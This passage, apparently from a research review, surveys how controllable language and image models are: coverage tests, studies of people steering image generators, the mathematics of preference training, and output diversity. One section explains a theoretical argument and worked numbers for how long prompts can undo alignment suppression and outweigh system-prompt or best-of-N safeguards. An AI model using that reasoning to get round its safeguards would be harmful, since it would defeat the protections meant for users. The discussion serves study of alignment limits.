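Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered a wider range of formality with five examples and a single turn than with five turns of corrections and no examples. The reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B. Although each correction stated the target and the last score, the models still often overshot the target. For the two stronger models, this was more visible when they had examples.

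Three of Qwen3-4B's conversations illustrate steering by number. For a target of 25.65%, the model first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24% after a single correction. For 76.19%, it went from 64.04% to 76.31%. For 96.31%, its first answer scored 99.72%, and its score never fell below 99.62% in four corrections. By then it was only changing the ending of one sentence, from "at once" to "immediately" to "without delay" and back to "at once". All five answers were within the tolerance of 0.1, so this conversation still counts towards coverage of the top of the scale.

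Qwen3-4B generally picked the example closest to the requested formality, kept its theme or sentence structure, and changed a few words. This is a sensible way to hit a score, but it lets a model cover the entire formality scale with variations on five sentences. The 100% coverage is therefore little evidence that a user could get, for example, a good formal letter to a landlord.

### Counting, placing and colouring in pictures

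The image tests used four generators, including SDXL and two versions of FLUX, and gave each a single request with no earlier conversation. The coverage figures therefore can't show whether an earlier exchange would reduce coverage.

To test counting, the researchers asked for 0 to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, repeated this for 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an object detector. FLUX-s did best. Asking for more objects reliably produced more of them, with correlations above 0.9, but for the median kind of object the count was off by 3.52 on average. Always drawing ten objects would give an average error of about 5.2. Some of the measured error may come from the detector, which can miscount crowded pictures.

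The generators had more difficulty with location. When asked to put an object in a corner or in the centre, they favoured the centre and produced the top corners least often. FLUX-s could produce all five positions and was the most accurate of the four generators, but it was still far from reliable.

FLUX-s and SDXL covered the whole range of colour saturation but were very poorly calibrated, with a correlation below 0.1 between the requested and actual saturation. *GenCtrl* calls saturation "not controllable" in its main text, but the caption to the results calls these two models "theoretically controllable". The caption is right by the paper's own definition, which requires only that each value appear in the outputs. For someone typing a percentage, the main text is closer to the truth. That user would do better to generate a batch of pictures and keep the closest one, or to use the saturation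 slider in a photo editor.

### Values that the test doesn't cover

*GenCtrl* states that a target outside the estimated reachable set is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. This is too strong if "unreachable" means that no prompt would work. The theorem covers only values that appear with probability at least p when messages are drawn from the chosen distribution. In the toy system from the start, under greedy decoding, only prompt 3 produces C. If the test drew that prompt one time in a thousand, 597 samples would miss C about 55% of the time, although anyone who knew the prompt could always get C.

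The formality test used a single message template with a number in it, followed by automatic corrections. Users rarely ask for a story that is 25.65% formal. A person who wanted casual writing from SmolLM3-3B might ask for a text message to an old friend, and the 57% doesn't measure whether that would work. The researchers report checking that the requested formality scores can be reached with some input, and they say that their guarantees don't transfer to other prompts, other starts or another readout. So a gap in coverage shows that one way of asking doesn't work from every start.

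The choice of conversation openings can also make a model look more controllable than it would be in use. The openings were unrelated to formality, and *GenCtrl* cites earlier work in which models needed longer conversations when the existing text conflicted with the request. A deployed system may well start with such a conflict, for example if its system prompt asks for a professional tone and the user wants slang.

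The method can in principle measure several properties at once, which would cover more of what a model has learned than a single property does, but the number of bins multiplies. Six unrelated properties with ten bins each make a million combinations. For every combination to count, p could be at most one in a million, and a single start would take about 17 million samples. Properties that vary together need fewer bins, and the researchers suggest coarse divisions, such as safe and unsafe, when there would be too many bins. Even so, this kind of sampling can't measure what share of a model's possible texts or pictures users can reach. It can answer narrower questions, such as whether users can get both short and long answers.

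### Larger models

The researchers also compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, without giving them examples. Coverage of formality rose with size up to 14 billion, while calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion. The largest version's answers followed the requests to some extent, but its average error was still about 0.25, the same as if it had answered every request with a text of formality 0.5. Qwen3-4B with five examples and five turns had a median error of 0.09. These figures suggest that examples helped more than extra weights, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the comparison of sizes used one turn or five.

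String length showed a similar pattern to formality, while average word length improved abruptly at 4 billion weights. Bigger models would probably do better on such simple tasks, but these trends don't show how much better. As The Decoder points out, the study left out frontier models such as GPT-5, which many people use every day. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a broader benchmark that maps the limits of control across several domains and levels of detail.

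The method isn't restricted to small models. Anyone with API access to a model could run a test like the one for formality, which would take at most 62,220 requests (12,444 conversations of up to five turns). The result would then describe the deployed system as a whole.

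## Whether people can get the output they have in mind

In the formality tests, a program wrote the messages and stated the target as a number. People usually start with a picture in their head or a rough idea of a sentence and have to find words for it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measured how close people get to an output that the model can certainly produce.

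### Producibility and steerability

A user with a purpose in mind would give each possible output x a score r(x). Let X be all possible outputs, S the outputs that the model can produce, and h the output the user ends up with. If r*(X) and r*(S) are the highest scores in the two sets, the user's shortfall is

r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The right-hand side subtracts r*(S) and adds it back. The first bracket is the producibility gap, the difference between the best output imaginable and the best one the model can produce. The second is the steerability gap, the difference between the model's best output and the one the user got. Neither gap can be negative, because S is part of X and h is part of S. Suppose the best imaginable poster for a school play would score 10, the best one the model can make would score 9, and the user gets one that scores 5. The producibility gap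 is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4.

Better training data may narrow the producibility gap, and a better interface may narrow the steerability gap. A model that can make only one picture has no steerability gap, since every user gets the best it can produce, but its producibility gap is large for nearly everyone. A model that can produce everything people want may still give them poor results if they cannot steer it.

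The split depends on what counts as "can produce", and Vafa and colleagues don't set a minimum probability. If S includes every output with a nonzero probability under a language model, the producibility gap is zero for any text a person could want, and even a very bad model's failures all count as failures of steering. The split is useful only if S leaves out outputs with negligible probabilities.

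The experiments avoid this problem by using one of the model's own outputs as the goal. The researchers generate an output g, show it to a participant and ask for something as close to it as possible. An output x scores r(x) = −d(g, x), where d is how far apart other people judge two outputs to be. Since d(g, g) = 0, g gets the highest possible score, 0. The model produced g, so r*(X) and r*(S) are both 0, and so is the producibility gap. The whole shortfall is d(g, h), the distance between the goal and the participant's result, h.

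Goals chosen this way are mostly outputs the model produces readily. In the toy system, A would be the goal nine times out of ten with prompt 1, and C about once in a hundred. People who want rare outputs would probably do worse than the participants in these experiments.

### Five attempts at a picture

The main study used ten image generators from five families, including Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Flux. The researchers made each goal image by giving the generator a caption from PixelProse, a collection of detailed image descriptions. At least one prompt could therefore produce each goal image, given the right seed. Participants saw neither the caption nor the seed.

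Each of the 277 participants had five attempts at each of two goal images, and saw the result after every prompt. This produced 2,770 pictures for 554 goals. Other people then gave 18,550 ratings. For one question, they rated how satisfied they would be if they had wanted the goal image and received the participant's picture instead. They rated 60% of the pictures unsatisfactory. They would have been very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. These percentages seem to count early attempts along with later ones, so the 60% isn't the share of people who failed in all five.

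Practice helped only modestly. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for SD3-large, a Stable Diffusion model, to 74% for Photon-flash from Luma Labs, with standard errors of four or five percentage points. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones in the same family. DALL-E 3 normally rewrites prompts before generating an image, so that rewriting may account for part of its 58%.

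The results were slightly more favourable on an automatic measure, DreamSim, a neural network that scores how similar two images look. Its scores roughly agreed with the human ratings. For the eight generators that accept a seed, the average score rose about 9%, from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth, a gain much larger than the standard errors. Participants got closer on average, but any one of them still had a substantial chance of finishing further away than they started.

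Vafa and colleagues also asked raters whether a participant's prompt better described the goal picture or the picture it had produced. Raters chose the goal 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% of the time for fifth prompts. The researchers read the 54% as evidence that the generators failed to draw what people described. It is weak evidence, because raters would choose the goal about 50% of the time if the prompts fitted both pictures equally well. The 62% is stronger evidence, because by the fifth prompt people had presumably added details of the goal that the generators often left out.

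### Learning or luck

Someone who tries five prompts and keeps the best picture will usually improve on the first one, even if they learn nothing. In the main study, the best attempt scored 23% higher on DreamSim than the first. To estimate how much of this was luck, the researchers used blind rewriting. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the first prompt from each of 100 of the five-attempt series and asked for more detailed variations, without telling it anything about the goal or the pictures.

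They generated a picture from each variation, took the score of the one most similar to the goal, and subtracted the score of the participant's first attempt. If none of the new pictures beat that attempt, the improvement counted as zero. Blind rewriting achieved 52% of the human improvement with four rewrites, the same number as the participants had, and 87% with 20.

The increase from 52% to 87% is about what chance alone would give. If each picture's similarity to the goal were an independent draw from the same bell curve, the best of five would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the first, and the best of 21 would be 1.89 above it, about 1.6 times as far. The measured ratio, 87 to 52, is about 1.7.

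The other 48% of the human improvement at an equal number of tries is the best available estimate of what people gained by looking at the goal and their results. It may somewhat understate learning, because GPT-4o was told to add detail and the goals came from detailed captions, so its blind rewrites benefited from good general advice. Every rewrite in the main setup also used a new seed. Running the first prompt four more times with new seeds would have separated the effect of the new wording from that of the seed.

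Blind rewriting changes the prompt without using the goal, but choosing the best picture at the end requires knowing the goal. A real user knows it, so a user who can generate 20 pictures could ask for 20 variations and pick one, and would get most of the benefit of revising the prompt by hand.

### Rewriting a headline

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller study with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model first rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone to create the goal. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts to make the model turn the original into the goal. Their prompts couldn't include any word from the goal that wasn't also in the original, since otherwise they could have told the model to repeat the goal.

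The study had 62 participants and 118 goals, and 70 other people supplied 2,030 ratings. The raters were very satisfied with fewer than one result in five. They judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first in 47% of comparisons, with a standard error of three points, so there is no sign that revising the instructions helped. The share was highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 59%, and lowest for GPT-4o, at 40%.

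One participant had to get a model to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son had learned into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The model's first attempt contained "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant couldn't write "Sopranos", so they later asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, presumably as a hint, and it responded with a headline about "High Notes of Heredity". The first attempt was arguably closer to the goal than any later one.

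The ban on words is necessary for the test, but it makes the task unlike everyday writing, where someone who wants "Sopranos" in a headline can normally type it. Participants in the image study could use any words they liked, so this study is weaker evidence about everyday writing than the image study is about everyday pictures.

### What the seed contributes

Some of the difference between a goal image and an attempt comes from the starting noise, which participants couldn't describe. To test its effect, the researchers limited one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to one, two or three seeds instead of its usual 4.3 billion or so. With a single seed, the attempt and the goal image started from identical noise, so only the prompt could differ.

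As the number of seeds fell, people got closer to the goal, but the generator's range shrank. The researchers measured range by taking 50 pictures from other generators and checking how close each version of the generator could come to them with variations of the original prompt. This search stopped at 30 pictures, and a version with few seeds may have had fewer tries, so the loss of range may be partly an artefact. Still, one would expect some loss when the generator can produce fewer pictures.

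Letting participants choose the seed had no such effect. Their average DreamSim score was 0.674, compared with 0.672 for participants who couldn't choose. The setting was of little use because there were billions of seeds and participants had no way to tell which one had produced the goal.

These results don't show how satisfied people could be with perfect wording and ordinary luck. The researchers could have measured this by running the original captions again with fresh seeds and having people rate the pictures. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 60% would disappear with better prompts.

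### Choosing pictures instead of words

Vafa and colleagues also tested a way of steering that needs only one written prompt. The system generates a picture from the prompt, then offers two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture. The user makes this choice in each of four rounds. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), a master's thesis from the same project, describes the wider aim as building tools that help people work out and express what they want.

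The variations come from the starting noise. If z is the noise behind the current picture and ε is fresh noise, the new noise is

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √[(1 − s)² + s²]

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. At s = 0.1, the old noise has a weight of 0.99 and the fresh noise 0.11, so the picture should change only a little. At s = 1, none of the old noise remains. Dividing by the square root keeps the strength of the noise constant, because the variances of the two independent sources add up to (1 − s)² + s².

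In one version of the system, s was random. In the other, a program used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to learn how large s should be in each round. It ran 60,000 simulated sessions in which an artificial user always chose the option that DreamSim rated closest to the goal. The system then used the learned settings with real people, whose goals it didn't know.

The experiment had 500 participants and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. Some goals came from PixelProse captions and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first was, with the average gain in DreamSim score in brackets.

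| Way of steering | Caption goals | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% (0.025) | 56.2% (0.029) |
| Choosing pictures, random changes | 62.0% (0.040) | 66.8% (0.053) |
| Choosing pictures, learned changes | 74.2% (0.053) | 70.7% (0.072) |

The average gain from learned changes was more than twice that from rewriting prompts. Their advantage over random changes is less certain, because most of those differences are within the margin of error.

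The comparison favours choosing pictures over rewriting prompts in two ways. Participants who chose pictures saw nine, while those who rewrote prompts saw five. Those choosing pictures could also keep a good one once they had it, whereas for those rewriting prompts the fifth picture counted even if the third was better. But participants who chose pictures couldn't correct their first prompt, and a product could let people both choose pictures and rewrite prompts.

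It is also unclear how much the method would help with a better generator. With the eight newer models in the main study, rewriting prompts raised the DreamSim score by 0.056 between the first and fifth attempts, about as much as the best picture-choosing method gained on caption goals with the old model.

### How the task differs from ordinary use

The 60% figure does not measure how often people are disappointed with image generators, because few people need to reproduce one particular picture. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* distinguishes tasks with a clearly defined goal from creative ones, where success depends more on exploring and selecting than on precision. Someone who wants a nice picture of a vineyard for a birthday card may be happy with an attempt that the raters called unsatisfactory. Their steerability gap may be close to zero, because many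 of the model's outputs would suit them nearly as well as the best one.

Participants also had help that most users lack, since they could look at the goal as often as they liked and compare every attempt with it. A designer with a vague idea of a logo, for example, has to work out what they want while trying to describe it. But an illustrator who needs the same character on every page of a book has nearly as strict a goal as the participants did.

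Another objection is that the limit may be language rather than the generators, since no short description can contain everything in a picture. Vafa and colleagues accept part of this, and the success of choosing pictures supports it. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) provides further support from models trained on flawed datasets. As the data got worse, prompts quickly stopped bringing out a concept, but adjusting the models' internal values often still worked. Some of what a model has learned can therefore be available through another control even when prompts can't reach it.

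Studies of people using image tools suggest the same. *OnomaCompass* (2026) presents a tool for exploring textures and compares it with Nano Banana, Google's conversational image model. Participants praised the control Nano Banana gave them over details when they could say clearly what they wanted. When they couldn't, some felt that prompting could express only "what is already in my head". The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asks users visual questions and writes the prompt from their answers. Of 1,199 logged actions, 56% were answers to these questions and 13% were additions or changes to the written requirements. Because the design encourages this pattern, the log shows that people will work this way but doesn't show whether their pictures were better.

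The steerability gap measures the model and its interface together, so it includes any failures that occur because users can't describe the output they want. A model that follows descriptions perfectly could still have a large gap if a text box is the only control.

### Newer models and conversational editing

The generators in the study date from 2022 to 2024, and people now use such models differently. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes ChatGPT's move from DALL-E, a separate model with little ability to hold a conversation, to models that use the whole conversation as context. In the main experiment, each new prompt produced a new picture. A participant who had the right harbour but the wrong boats could therefore lose the harbour while fixing the boats, whereas a good editing model would change only the boats.

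There is evidence that this kind of precision is still difficult for text. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested language models on rewriting and found that they changed properties of the text that nobody had asked them to change. For example, a request for simpler wording might also make a text less formal. Better prompts, generating several versions and keeping the best, and further training by reinforcement learning all helped to varying degrees, but the side effects remained a problem. The coverage tests on formality and length couldn't detect these side effects because they measured one property at a time.

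Image editing has a similar problem, which gets worse over a conversation. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) compared 16 editing models on 1,716 instructions spread over several turns. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 came first, followed by Nano Banana, FLUX.1-Kontext-max and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The overall brightness of the pictures drifted from turn to turn. The best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit, had trouble editing its own earlier outputs. All these models are at least a year old, and OpenAI has replaced its model several times.

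Small errors add up in long editing sessions. An editor with an independent 90% chance of handling each instruction correctly would get through ten edits without a mistake only 35% of the time. *ACEdit* (October 2026) argues that existing benchmarks, with three to five edits, are too short for drift to build up, so it uses chains of ten. It scores how well the final picture preserves everything outside the edits. It also checks whether the editor carried out the instructions, because an editor that skipped them would score perfectly on preservation.

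*Making Implicit Preservation Intent Explicit in Conversational Image Editing* (2026) tests whether models restore what an earlier edit hid, which users would hardly think to request. For example, if one edit puts sunglasses on a person and a later edit removes them, the same eyes should reappear. People rated eight models on 40 such sequences, judging separately whether the hidden part returned correctly, whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and whether the model followed the instruction.

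These benchmarks give every model a fixed list of instructions, so they test whether a model can follow them, not whether a person can work out what to ask for. They also accept a wider range of results than tests of exact reproduction do. *VINCIE* (2025) introduced a set of 100 five-turn editing sessions with no reference image for the final result, because many pictures can satisfy one request. This is closer to ordinary use, but a model can pass every step and still produce a picture far from the one the user had in mind.

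None of these studies had people try to reproduce an image that a current model had made. Such a test would show whether the 60% has fallen. It would have to bar participants from uploading the goal as a reference image, for the same reason that the headline study banned the goal's words.

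## How preference training makes outputs rarer without deleting them

Chat models such as GPT-4o have gone through preference training, which reshapes the learned distribution before any user writes a prompt. The developer usually starts with a model that has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, and asks people, or sometimes another model, which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these judgements to train a second network that assigns a score, the reward r(x, y), to any answer y to a prompt x, then adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward network.

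### What the reward does to each probability

If the reward were all that counted, the ideal model would give its highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model π_ref. As Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write it, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

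E is the average over answers drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible π is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this π*, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*, so π* is the maximum.

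The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so any answer that had a positive probability before training still has one at the optimum. A corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this for a reference model that gives every option some probability. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call this kind of training support-preserving in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. The formula also doesn't allow new answers to enter the support, because an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

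For two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the new odds are the old odds times exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β). Suppose the odds of a rude answer against a polite one are 1 to 10 before training, and the rude answer's reward is lower by 2. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds by e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, which leaves them at about 1 to 220,000. A user who needed 11 tries on average to see the rude answer now needs about 220,000. With β = 1, the same reward gap would leave the odds at about 1 to 74. Answers with equal rewards keep the same odds against each other.

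### The argument that a prompt can undo suppression

Nobody will repeat a prompt 220,000 times, but a different prompt may make the answer common again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that such a prompt always exists for behaviour that training has made rare without removing it. They assume the following:

1. The distribution of the unprompted model is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊, and α is above zero.
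2. The components stay distinguishable. Each new sentence of a text drawn from P₋ is on average likelier under P₋ than under P₊, by at least a fixed factor, however long the text already is.
3. P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
4. The user can write as long a prompt as the job takes.

It follows that some prompt brings the whole model's average score down to γ, or as close to γ as the user likes. The proof uses Bayes' rule. A prompt shifts the weights of the two components according to how well each predicts the prompt, so every sentence in it that is more likely under P₋ than under the other component moves weight towards P₋.

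Suppose that α is 0.001 and that each sentence of the prompt is three times likelier under P₋. The odds in favour of P₋ start at 1 to 999 and reach 3ⁿ to 999 after n sentences. P₋ first becomes more likely than not after seven sentences, when the odds are 2,187 to 999, a probability of 69%. After ten sentences the probability is 98%. If training had made P₋ a thousand times rarer still, the user would need 13 sentences instead of seven to make it more likely than not.

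The prompt can be short because its length depends on the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues guarantee success with a prompt of

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / d

sentences, where ε is how far above γ the final score may remain and d is the minimum average gain in log-likelihood per sentence (log 3 in the example). Some common safeguards raise this number only modestly. If the platform draws N answers and shows the best-behaved one, the guarantee needs another log N / d sentences, about four for N = 100 in the example. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds a number of sentences roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more than in a single prompt.

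Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 Meta model, using a fine-tuned model to represent the badly behaved component. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the observed length was similar. An aligning system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. For the model before preference training, their estimate of d was a fifth as large. This suggests that preference training may make a behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out, though Wolf and colleagues leave that as a conjecture.

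### How well the premises hold

Anyone can write a distribution as a mixture of two others, so the mixture premise rules nothing out. The requirement that the components stay distinguishable is much stronger. A model that gives a forbidden answer once in a thousand times, whatever the user writes, is still a mixture, but every prompt is equally likely under both components, so no prompt changes the odds of that answer. Real models respond to the way a prompt is written, which makes the requirement plausible for something like a hostile tone. The experiment can't confirm that real models meet it, because nobody knows how to extract their components, and the stand-in had been trained to behave differently.

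The KL formula is also in tension with the premise that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt, because the formula applies the reward again under each new prompt. If the reward gap is still 2, a prompt that makes the rude and the polite answer equally likely in the reference model leaves the odds of rudeness at 1 to 22,000 in the trained model. To make the two answers equally likely in the trained model, a prompt would have to raise the odds of rudeness in the reference model to 22,000 to 1. No prompt can do this if even the reference model's rudest component is polite once in a thousand answers. However, a learned reward is probably less reliable on prompts unlike those in training, so the gap may shrink or disappear on such prompts.

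Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on prompt length could protect a model in theory. In the example, the platform would have to limit users to six sentences, which would ruin most products. If each sentence were only 1.01 times more likely under P₋, reaching even odds would take 695 sentences, so a limit would be more practical.

Top-p sampling can exclude a suppressed answer under one prompt but not under another, as it did with C in the toy system. Wolf and colleagues argue that neither top-p sampling nor greedy decoding would keep their prompts from working, because the prompts make the whole model behave like P₋.

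Finally, real training may not end at the optimum. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a single outcome, and the KL penalty only opposes this push and needs careful tuning. Some developers leave the penalty out. Without it, the theoretical end point gives zero probability to everything except the top-scoring answers, although an actual network with finite token scores still gives every answer a little probability. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, but this finding doesn't extend to other methods.

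The mixture argument doesn't depend on training reaching the optimum, because it requires only that α be positive. It gives good reason to doubt that suppression alone will stop a determined user, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how long the prompt must be for a particular model. It also doesn't apply if the model lacks the knowledge that the behaviour requires.

### Repetition in harmless answers

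Preference training affects ordinary requests too. Zhang and colleagues asked a model three times for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". All three opened with the disappearance of a woman called Elara, whose side of the bed was cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced a similar pattern, stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data.

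Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the effect on tasks where the correct distribution is known. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 52% of the time. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always answered A.

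The model still gave the missing answers some probability. On tasks with a stated target, the most likely token was between about 40 and several million times as likely as the runner-up, a gap of 3.75 to more than 16 on a natural-log scale. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are to open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for a metaphor about time. They took 100 of these from a collection of 26,000 requests and generated 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They used another network to turn each answer into a vector, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between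 one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two related Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Any two sensible answers to one question will be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, so the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for unrelated requests is too low a baseline for judging repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is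 real, but the embedding scores exaggerate it.

Both teams found that one idea dominates the models' metaphors for time. A river appears in 80.5% of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. It is unknown whether the models repeat themselves more than people would, because neither team has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

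### Where the narrowing comes from

The KL formula leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged, so it needs a further ingredient to explain why a model favours one of many equally good stories. Zhang and colleagues propose that the people who compare answers prefer familiar text. They write the reward as r = r_true + a log π_ref, where r_true is the real quality of the answer and a measures the taste for typical text. Substituting this into the optimum gives

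π* ∝ π_ref^γ exp(r_true / β), with γ = 1 + a/β

If a is positive, γ is above 1, and training sharpens the distribution much as a low temperature does. With γ = 3, three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would end up at about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. To test whether a is positive, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. When rating helpfulness, the raters tended to favor the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability. The estimate of a was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

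This bias can't be the whole explanation. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that the target distribution tends to be concentrated when the KL penalty is weak and correct answers all earn the same reward, so a model can produce a narrow range of outputs even if its training worked as designed.

Much of the loss of diversity also comes before preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a version from every training stage. They compared 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, using four measures of diversity. The table shows the average distance in meaning between answers as a share of the distance before post-training. It also includes Zhang and colleagues' figures for poems by Tulu 3, another open model.

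| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights (Zhang and colleagues) | 46% | 24% | not given |

Think lost most of its diversity in the SFT stage, where it trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from the post-SFT version of Think and trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the diversity before DPO reduced it again. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of their diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which SFT instead preserved diversity and DPO destroyed it. The results are compatible if the training examples matter as much as the method,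 as Karouzos and colleagues argue.

Jang and colleagues also found more repetition after each training stage in an earlier Olmo model. They found it too in a Mistral model whose developer describes only supervised fine-tuning. Preference training causes part of the narrowing, and the sharpening formula covers only that part.

### Prompts that recover some of the range

The other answers are still in the distribution, so a different prompt may produce them. Zhang and colleagues tested a method they call verbalized sampling, in which the user requests five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. They suggest that a model that tends to give a single joke after training may also tend to give a single list, and that a list with probabilities can resemble the spread of jokes in the original training data.

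On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of plain requests. Diversity here is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the answers, as a percentage. For Tulu 3, the base model scored 45.4%. After DPO, plain requests scored 10.8% and verbalized sampling about 30%, recovering a little over half of the lost diversity. A language model rated the poems about as good as those from plain requests, although the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat in smaller models.

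The same objection applies to these scores as to those in *Artificial Hivemind*, since more distant vectors needn't mean different ideas. Human ratings are better evidence. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of outputs as follows:

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
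| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar result for simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a prompt that just asked for all of them covered 92.8%, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

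Listing works less well if the user wants a single surprising answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. With these two, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, and roughly twice as many answers could not be classified. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase was not statistically significant, so the two rewordings did not clearly add new ideas.

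*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) calls a repeated answer shallow if it disappears when the researcher reframes the question, and deep if it persists. Users can get past a shallow answer by rephrasing, but a deep one requires another approach, such as asking for a full list.

Asking the model to state the distribution can also work. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probabilities instead of a single answer, the error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The error is the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. On 100 opinion-survey questions, asking once for the distribution of the public's answers gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the model answered separately as each of 100 imaginary respondents. This method suits a researcher who wants the spread of opinion, but it doesn't produce outputs such as stories.

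Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone. Their main evidence is that the Think models' outputs stayed just as uniform when the models' written reasoning was switched off. That experiment doesn't test list prompts, and the results for verbalized sampling suggest that users can recover a good deal of the diversity. But users have to know the technique, which is why Jiang and colleagues want training to preserve diversity by default.

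### Which part of the narrowing is useful

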